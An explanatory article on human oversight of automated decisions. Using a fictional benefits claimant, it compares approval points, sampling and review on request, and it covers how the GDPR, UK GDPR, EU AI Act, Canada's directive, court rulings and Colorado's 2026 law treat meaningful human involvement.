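# Governing AI outputs through workflows, approval points and human decisions

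## What does it mean to govern AI outputs through the process around them?

Workflow control means governing artificial intelligence (AI) by fixing the steps that its outputs must pass through before or after they take effect. An output is anything an AI system produces for use, such as a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a text, a piece of code or a proposed action. The most familiar step is a human check, as when a doctor confirms a diagnosis or an official signs a decision letter. Such checks are now common in law. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States alone that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

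A rule can also target the model, by governing how a developer builds and tests it, or the outcome, by setting who pays when somebody is harmed. Some statutes mix these approaches. For systems it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act requires a risk evaluation before sale, documentation, and monitoring throughout the system's life, as well as human oversight during use, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains.

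It can be hard to tell what a rule about AI models covers. Developers often make a product by adding tools and memory to an existing model, with different companies supplying different layers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that a blurred boundary between model and system leads to misplaced duties and gaps in enforcement. Liability has a different weakness, because it applies only after the harm and the injured person has to win the case. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article on negligence and product liability, argues that contract terms and other features of current law distance AI companies from the harm their products cause, which lowers the victim's chance of being compensated.

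A process rule governs how an output is used. A rule that a person must approve every refusal of benefits applies equally to a neural network, a spreadsheet formula and whatever later replaces them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly advises that regulators should generally choose what to regulate by its application and consequences, because rules tied to technical details go out of date and catch the wrong systems. The drawback of a process rule is that an organisation can carry out every step without changing any outcome.

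### One agency, one claim

A fictional benefits agency receives 20,000 claims a month and has bought a model that reads each claim and recommends "pay" or "refuse". The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the organisation that built it is the developer. The example is close to current practice. Michigan uses an AI "case reader" on applications for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Florida lawmakers have put an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

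One of this month's claims comes from a hotel cleaner whose employer has cut her hours. She declares $600 in income, but the payroll record shows $1,400 because it includes $800 in back wages. That total is over the agency's $1,000 limit, though the agency's rules do not count back wages. She also filed four days late after a stay in hospital, and the agency may excuse lateness for good cause. The model recommends "refuse", and the workflow determines what happens to her claim next.

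### The main workflow controls

Under approval before effect, the recommendation has no force until a caseworker accepts it. This creates an approval point, a step at which the process stops until an authorised person, or an authorised check such as a software test, lets it continue. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a gate. They contrast it with a switch, such as a veto window, where the output takes effect unless someone stops it. The two can look much the same on a caseworker's screen, but if the caseworker is off sick, a gate keeps the cleaner's claim in a queue, while a veto window lets her refusal letter go out. An influential scale of automation puts gates and veto windows at levels five and six, which in Baum and Laux's view hides a difference in kind.

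An agency that cannot check every claim may review a sample. Suppose staff draw 400 of a month's 20,000 decisions at random and find 20 of them wrong. The agency can infer that about 1,000 of the month's decisions were wrong (sampling error makes the plausible range roughly 600 to 1,500), but it can name only 20 of the people affected. The cleaner had a one in fifty chance of being in the sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling examines decisions only after they take effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

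Sampling is better suited to repairing the system. A reviewer who sees several claims fail over back wages can correct the individual files and also report the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates this double role with a radiologist who overrides a faulty output and also alerts the people overseeing the whole system. The agency could also hold back the month's letters until staff have finished checking. The review would then count as coming before effect, because Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes.

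Escalation sends selected cases to a person while the others go through automatically. The cleaner's claim is a natural candidate, because the EDPS gives income records that conflict with declared income as an example of what a welfare system should hand over to a human operator. Whether a caseworker sees her claim depends on the trigger. If the agency escalates claims with conflicting records, a caseworker sees it. If the agency instead escalates claims with low model confidence scores, and hers has a high score, the refusal goes out without a person seeing it. Even a claim with a low score won't reach a caseworker unless the designers have built in a way to hand it over.

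With review on request, a person looks at the file after the decision, and only if the claimant asks. The cleaner has to open the letter, work out what went wrong and manage without the money in the meantime. MIDAS, the system Michigan introduced in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims, shows that a chance to respond can offer little protection. It flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and charged them. If no reply came, the state began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. Crootof and colleagues recount that all of this happened without human involvement. Route Fifty reports that more than 40,000 people were charged in the first two years.

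Two-person approval, or the "four-eyes principle", requires a second person to agree to a decision. The EDPS describes a sequential form, in which the second person sees and checks the first person's decision, and a parallel form, in which both decide without knowing the other's answer. The sequential form leaves a clear record of who decided what, while the parallel form better prevents the second person from simply going along with the first person's decision.

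A reserved decision is one that law or policy requires a person to make, whatever the machine recommends. The agency might reserve accusations of fraud. Michigan similarly promised, after a class-action suit, to involve a person in every fraud determination. Unlike an officer at an ordinary approval point, who starts from the recommendation, an officer making a reserved decision is supposed to start from the file, and may treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence or ignore it.

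Agencies can combine these controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests layering them according to the stakes, with individual approval only for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. Our agency might pay small claims automatically and check a sample later, require approval of every refusal, and reserve fraud decisions for staff.

### In, on and out of the loop

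Much of the literature describes these arrangements by a person's position relative to a loop. A person is in the loop when every decision requires that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when the system decides by default, while the person watches and can stop or change what it does. A person is out of the loop, or "off" it, when nobody reviews, approves or otherwise oversees the decisions.

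Writers define these terms differently. The first two definitions above follow Baum and Laux. Crootof and colleagues count anyone able to intervene in an individual decision as in the loop. They deliberately include people who can't usefully intervene, because the law often puts such people in that role.

Whether a human is "in the loop" also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. No human is in the loop if the lift's task is to move between floors on request, since lift operators have gone, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, when a caseworker presses "send" on the cleaner's letter, a human is in the loop for issuing the letter but not for assessing her income, and the agency could still truthfully tell her that a human took part.

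### What the human step is for

Policymakers who put a person into such a process rarely say what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues argue that unless the role is stated, nobody can tell whether the person is helping. They list nine possible roles: correcting the system, keeping it running or stopping it during a failure, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility, showing that somebody has taken action, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and linking the system to its users. One person often fills several of these roles.

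The most obvious purpose of governing outputs this way is to catch errors. An audit of MIDAS found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings it made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The gap suggests that review reduced errors, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. A process in which 44 per cent of accusations are false is still very bad.

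A reviewer's effect on errors depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the model gets 1,000 of the 20,000 claims wrong and caseworkers review them all. If they correct 600 of the wrong recommendations, their catch rate is 60 per cent. If they also wrongly change 380 of the 19,000 correct ones, their false override rate is 2 per cent, and the month ends with 780 wrong decisions. At a false override rate of 4 per cent, it would end with 1,160, more than the 1,000 the model would have produced alone.

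Exercising discretion is different work, because a recommendation can follow the general rule correctly and still be wrong for the person in front of the official. Crootof and colleagues imagine a medical model that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. In the cleaner's case, the agency needs someone who reads payroll records carefully to find her back wages, and someone with the authority to excuse her late form.

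The step may also exist so that somebody gives the cleaner reasons for the refusal, which she needs to decide whether to accept or challenge it. She may find reasons more persuasive when they come from a person. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. But a caseworker who doesn't know how the model arrived at "refuse" can only rationalise the decision afterwards.

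Another purpose is to assign responsibility. This is fair when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they could not affect.

Sometimes the purpose of an approval step is to slow the system down. Regulators could curb high-frequency trading, for instance, by requiring a person to approve each trade. If the agency's caseworkers can release only a few hundred refusals a day, that cap limits how many wrong refusals go out before anyone spots a fault, even if no caseworker reads a file closely.

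These purposes call for different powers, so a step can serve one and fail another. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A person there to justify the result needs insight into the decision but not the power to change it, and a liability sponge may only need to be present. Suppose a caseworker at the agency's approval point has the full payroll file but may reverse a refusal only on grounds of income. The caseworker catches the mistake about back wages, but the cleaner still gets nothing because only a manager may excuse the late form. If a supervisor there instead signs 500 refusals in an afternoon, each refusal has a responsible person's name on it and has waited a few hours, but nobody has read it. For public benefits, *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub,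 treats actual power to intercede as part of what oversight means.

A human step can even do harm by reassuring people. In-Mind describes two imaginary hospitals with the same diagnostic tool, one fully automated and one where doctors review the results. Research suggests that people feel more comfortable with the second, but a doctor's approval does not by itself make a diagnosis more accurate. A caseworker's signature on the refusal letter might likewise persuade the cleaner that asking for a review is pointless.

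Baum and Laux go further and argue that when the process requires a person's approval, that person is part of the process and not its overseer. They say a well-prepared monitor outside the process may protect people better than a required approver who checks only superficially. This is persuasive for faults that recur across thousands of claims, but less so for the cleaner this month, whom a monitor can help only by noticing her claim before the letter goes out.

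### How a review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. A caseworker with this bias opens the cleaner's payroll record, sees the line for back wages and agrees with "refuse" anyway. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, so a caseworker who does it never opens the record. Reviewers may do this because of decisions made well above them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed its debt notices without proper review, which the EDPS attributes partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

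Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. For example, a caseworker reads the tenth file of the day carefully but skims the two-hundredth. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue among users of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. These users approve one prompt after another to keep the agent working, and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

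Lawyers use the term "meaningful human involvement" for the test of whether a person took real part in a decision, with the information, time and authority to change it. They call a decision about a person that fails this test "solely automated". The cleaner whose refusal was one of the supervisor's 500 may therefore have received a solely automated decision, even though a person signed it.

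## What human steps does the law require, and when?

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom has special rules for solely automated decisions, so it matters whether the cleaner's refusal counts as one. Other laws require a human step because of what a system is for or how much harm its decisions could do, and the agency must still follow them even if a caseworker signs the refusal. The agency's duties to the cleaner therefore depend a good deal on where the agency is.

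### A ban with exceptions: the EU's GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may therefore take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

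A refusal of benefits has a legal effect, so an agency in an EU country would need one of these exceptions before it let the model refuse claims alone. The agency has no contract with the cleaner, and her consent would be hard to defend, since a person who needs the money can hardly say no. It would therefore need a statute that authorizes the automated refusals. Alternatively, a caseworker could take a real part in every refusal, and Article 22 would no longer apply. The Article has no rule about how many of the model's mistakes the caseworker must find.

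In November 2025 the European Commission tried to loosen Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the present wording, a loan applicant can argue that a bank's automated refusal was not "necessary" because a clerk could have decided instead. One change would have removed that argument by allowing automation even where a person could have made the decision.

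The EU has not adopted the rewrite. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' negotiators appear to have dropped it from their February 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, lists the original Article 22 as still in force. The compromise draft is not binding, however, and the change could return in later negotiations.

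### Permission with safeguards: the UK GDPR

After Brexit, the UK kept the EU's wording, with the same three exceptions, until Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine alone take most significant decisions about people, provided that it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

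A ban similar to the old one still applies to "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, a machine may make it alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. In the cleaner's claim, the agency needs the four safeguards if the model reads only her payroll record. If the model also reads her hospital letter to judge whether her lateness was excusable, it is using health data, and the agency needs one of these stronger grounds.

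The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes two human steps that are easy to confuse. "Human involvement" happens while the organisation is making the decision, and helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. "Human intervention" happens afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review a solely automated decision, and the reviewer must be able to change it.

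For the cleaner, the British rule moves the human step from before the refusal to after it, and she has to ask for it. This lets an agency spend its caseworkers' hours on the claims that people dispute, instead of involving a person before every refusal. But, as with MIDAS, a chance to respond does not help people who miss the letter.

In Britain, Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A regulation could settle whether a caseworker who reads only the model's summary is meaningfully involved. The same Article lets ministers add to the four safeguards but not amend the list itself.

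### A duty on design and staffing: the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight depend on a system's purpose. They apply to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits. The duties fall on both the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and the deployer.

The developer's duty is in Article 14. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

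- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The agency's caseworker would therefore need to know, for example, that the model often misreads payroll records with more than one kind of payment. The caseworker would also need a way to set aside a "refuse" output on screen. The developer can build these measures into the product or specify them for the agency to carry out.

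Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system, even if the system only assists a human decision.

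Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. The provisions above contain no general requirement that a person approve each output. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can halt the model has some of the five abilities Article 14 lists, while a caseworker who approves every refusal may have all of them. Which arrangement is enough for a benefits system depends on what "appropriate and proportionate" means in that setting.

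Article 14(5) is stricter and creates a true approval point for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that each person should form an independent view, but the Article does not expressly forbid the second from seeing the first's answer.

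A large exemption lifts the two-person check for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A police force could use the exemption if national law allowed it, but a private company scanning visitors to a stadium could not.

Police face a different approval point when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Article 26(10) requires them to seek authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts is exempt. Authorisation allows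 police to use the system for a given search but does not verify that a match is correct.

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

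### Requirements that rise with the stakes: Canada's directive

Canada's federal government ties the human step to the likely damage. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments, and it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. Before a department puts a system into service, it must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the score places the system at one of four levels. As the directive stood in April 2024, these were the main differences between them:

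| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none; brief | Moderate; short-term | High; hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Human intervention points along the way | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
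| Training for staff | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Who must approve the system's launch | Nobody | Nobody | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The directive requires two kinds of approval. At levels III and IV, the model's output cannot take effect in an individual case until an official has decided. A senior official or a committee of ministers must also approve the launch of the system itself. Departments must have outside experts review systems from level II upwards.

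If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, the cleaner's treatment would depend on the questionnaire. At level II, the agency could send the model's refusal without direct human involvement, but at level III an official would have to make the final decision. The scale lets departments automate trivial decisions without assigning a reviewer, and does so more directly than the GDPR's ban or the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Its weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire about their own projects, so an optimistic answer about reversibility could remove the official from the process. Publishing the results gives outsiders a chance to object. The Secretariat has since consulted on changes to the directive in a fourth review.

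### How a human step can switch a duty off

A human step can also release an organisation from a duty. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), points out that organisations must carry out human review to comply with British data protection law, but that this review can also take a decision outside the rules for solely automated decisions. An agency that adds enough human involvement no longer has to provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

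Suppose the British version of our agency refuses 5,000 claims a month. If it lets the model refuse them alone, it must give all 5,000 people information about the decision and offer each a human review. If a tenth of them ask for one, and a review takes half an hour, caseworkers spend 250 hours on reviews. If caseworkers instead examine every refusal properly before it goes out, at 15 minutes each, they spend 1,250 hours. If they click "approve" on each one after 20 seconds, they spend about 28 hours. The third arrangement can look just like the second in the agency's records, because both have a named official against every refusal.

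The third arrangement is unlawful if the agency treats it as human involvement and withholds the safeguards. It is also the cheapest, and somebody has to discover what the caseworkers are doing before the law can be enforced. Until then, the cleaner is worse off than if nobody had signed, because the signature adds no real check and the agency no longer tells her that she can have a person review the decision (she may still have a right of appeal under benefits law). The ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

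The AI Act similarly makes the duty to label published text depend partly on human review. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, a deployer must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. This could include an AI summary of a town council's decision that a newspaper posts on its website. The label is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

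The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) set fairly strict conditions for this exemption. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Alternatively, a responsible editor must have real power to approve, alter or reject it on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, a written editorial policy and a cursory sign-off do not count. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

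On paper, these conditions rule out nominal review. In one of the Commission's examples, a site fails to qualify for the exemption because a second AI system reviews and edits the articles and a human editor then only checks the grammar. But readers can't tell how an article was reviewed, because it carries no label if a person wrote it, if an editor properly checked an AI draft, or if an editor glanced at one and published it. Enforcement therefore depends on authorities asking publishers how they work. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

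There is a reasonable case for exempting an article from labelling when a competent editor has checked it. A label may put readers off needlessly, and the exemption encourages publishers to pay for the checking. The case depends on authorities being able to tell real review from nominal review at a tolerable cost.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system with a use on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The developer decides whether its system qualifies, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but it must document its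 reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendment simplified the registration.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to click "approve". Classification depends on the developer's intended purpose for the system, which a human approver does not change. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Developers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the system up. If one module extracts income figures, another compares them with an income limit and a third drafts the recommendation, the Commission would assess all three together.

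The benefits model is unlikely to be exempt under this reading, because it recommends an outcome and assessing a named claimant's finances probably counts as profiling. The developer might instead sell a product that summarises each file for a caseworker without recommending anything, and describe this as preparatory work. But if the summary reports "income $1,400, limit $1,000" and omits the back wages, a hurried caseworker will refuse the cleaner just as surely as if the product had recommended it. The Commission's draft is meant to prevent this by denying the exemption to components whose outputs materially influence an individual case. However, the developer classifies the product before selling it, when it can't know how closely caseworkers will follow the summaries, and it has an incentive to assume they will be diligent.

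Canada's directive shows that lawmakers can avoid much of this problem. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even to systems that only assist an official, including those where a person makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot escape the directive by adding a nominal approver, though it could still use one to satisfy the requirement for a human final decision at levels III and IV.

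### No required catch rate

None of the four instruments sets a standard for how well the human step must work, such as a minimum catch rate, a maximum false override rate or a minimum time per case. Two agencies could each have a model that gets 1,000 claims wrong in a month, with caseworkers correcting 600 of those errors at one agency and 50 at the other. If both agencies had trained their staff, authorised them to overturn refusals and told them about automation bias, an inspector who checked only for those things would pass both.

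Much of the AI Act's wording concerns conditions for good oversight. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is easier to show than being able to resist it. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the agency decides how many refusals a caseworker handles in a day. A court might hold that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but the Article does not mention time. The UK's articles and the GDPR depend on a judgement about whether a person took a meaningful part, but someone who did can still miss most errors.

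Canada comes closest to asking for results. Departments must monitor the outcomes of their systems and publish information on how effective and efficient those systems are. This could expose a department whose decisions are often wrong, but it would not necessarily reveal whether the officials who make the final decisions are correcting the system or merely agreeing with it.

There are good reasons not to write a single catch rate into law. A rate that is acceptable for late claim forms would be alarming for cancer scans, and a checklist from the EDPS (2026) advises institutions to match oversight to the context and the risk. A law could still require deployers to measure and report their own catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes a range of possible tests, from an inspector working through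 a checklist to researchers running experiments to find out whether oversight works. The agency could run a modest experiment by slipping claims with known errors into caseworkers' queues and counting how many they correct. This takes staff time, and the agency may not like the result. A checklist takes less staff time and is easier to pass, so the agency is more likely to choose it unless regulators ask for more.

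Technical standards could settle some of this for the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards", and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A standard on human oversight could specify how to test whether reviewers notice errors. But the standards are late, and EU lawmakers gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026. They also called on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place before the new dates.

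The Commission's guidance is also behind schedule. The law required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the Act. The guidelines will help developers work out whether Article 14 applies to them, but will not specify how many of a model's errors an agency's caseworker should catch. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, but following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

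## When does a person's involvement count as a human decision?

A supervisor who signs 500 refusals in an afternoon has formally taken part in 500 decisions. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), technology policy researcher Ben Wagner called this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation". The machine in effect decides, but because a person nominally reviews the decision, the rules for automated decisions don't apply. Wagner's examples include police searches based on airline passenger data and content moderation at Facebook.

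Courts and regulators have looked behind such signatures, though they don't all look for the same thing.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided how to use it.

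The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability. It also relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges reasoned that the law would have a gap if producing the score did not count as a decision, because the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had the explanation would not be required to give it to her.

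The ruling does not specify what counts as "strongly". Suppose our benefits model recommends 5,000 refusals and caseworkers go along with 4,900 of them. They might never have opened a file, or they might have read every file and found the model usually right. The court set no percentage and gave no method for telling these two cases apart.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a public employment service that used a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors made the final classification of each person, but the court held that whether this counted as a human decision depended on how far the estimate determined the classification in practice. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a person subject to such a decision can also demand an intelligible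 explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

### Reviewers whose work nobody could show

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could cite reviewers of its own. It had shut several drivers out of its app after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because members of a specialist team had investigated and two of them had to agree. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021.

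The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, concluding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side before deactivating their accounts. In a companion ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court ordered the company to disclose more about its automated decisions, including its use of a fraud score and an earnings profile. A judge imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber when it failed to give two drivers the information the court had ordered.

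The Uber ruling weakens the case for two-person approval, because two people who see only the same fraud flag can agree without adding anything to it. Uber lost because it could not show that its staff had studied the files, though they may well have done so.

The explicit test in British law is now whether a person was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Under the ICO's established guidance on AI and data protection, a reviewer must check the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh factors beyond the output. A caseworker who approves the cleaner's refusal after 20 seconds fails the first requirement, whatever powers the job description grants. British organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection law, but the test does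 not list what evidence would be enough.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado has written such a list. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, replaces a 2024 AI law that never came into operation. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services, which include public benefits. (The Act defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so lawyers could argue about whether a state benefits agency is one. A contractor that assesses claims for the agency fits the definition more easily.)

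The Act applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, whether or not the decision was solely automated. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people, ranking them or narrowing the options. A tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reader falls outside the Act, so a file summary that omits the cleaner's back wages might not be covered in Colorado.

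*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's Act with the automated decision rules under California's privacy law, which take effect on the same day. The Californian rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The benefits model therefore falls outside California's rules if the caseworker meets these conditions, but Colorado's Act can still cover it because a recommendation can influence someone who is thinking properly.

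Influence happens inside a person's head, which makes it hard to prove. The Colorado attorney general dealt with this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the attorney general presumes that it materially influenced the result. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

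- independently analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the deployer reached a decision at odds with the output also helps.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, such as interview notes and comments on the samples. In that case, the employer owes the rejected candidates nothing under the Act, because the tool did not materially influence the choice. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, no such evidence exists and the presumption stands. The employer must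 then tell the rejected candidates what part the tool played and, where commercially reasonable, offer them a human review.

A human step can still remove a deployer's duties in Colorado, as it can in Europe, but the deployer has to produce the evidence. This makes a cursory review riskier. Our agency's log would show 5,000 approvals in 28 hours, which would undermine any claim that caseworkers had the time they needed. A determined employer could still fabricate a record, for example with a form on which managers tick "reviewed work samples" for everyone. Interview notes are harder to fake in bulk, so much depends on which records the attorney general accepts as evidence.

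When a caseworker overrides an AI output, this shows that they were free to disagree with it, but not that they read the file or that the new decision was right. A caseworker who overturns one refusal in fifty at random has the same override rate as a careful colleague who finds one real error in fifty.

### What a review on request must contain

When a decision covered by the Act goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The person may then ask for "meaningful human review". Under the Act, the reviewer needs training and the power to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its weaknesses and the main factors behind its output.

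According to Staney, the adopted rules give the deployer 10 days to confirm a request for review, 45 days to complete the review, and 15 days to answer a request for more information about the tool. AI may not assist in the review, so an agency can't answer the cleaner's complaint about one model by running her payroll record through another.

Together, these limits can leave the cleaner without the money for 80 days. If the agency refuses her on 1 March and takes the full 30 days to tell her why, and she asks for a review five days later, the reviewer can lawfully take until 20 May. To soften this, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* included a provision suspending the adverse decision during the review "where possible".

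To kethe review independent, that draft also barred the original decision-maker and their subordinates from conducting it where feasible, and it barred management from steering the reviewer or retaliating. The deployer had to record who conducted the review, when, what evidence was available and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Written reasons had to address the affected person's own evidence instead of describing how the tool generally works.

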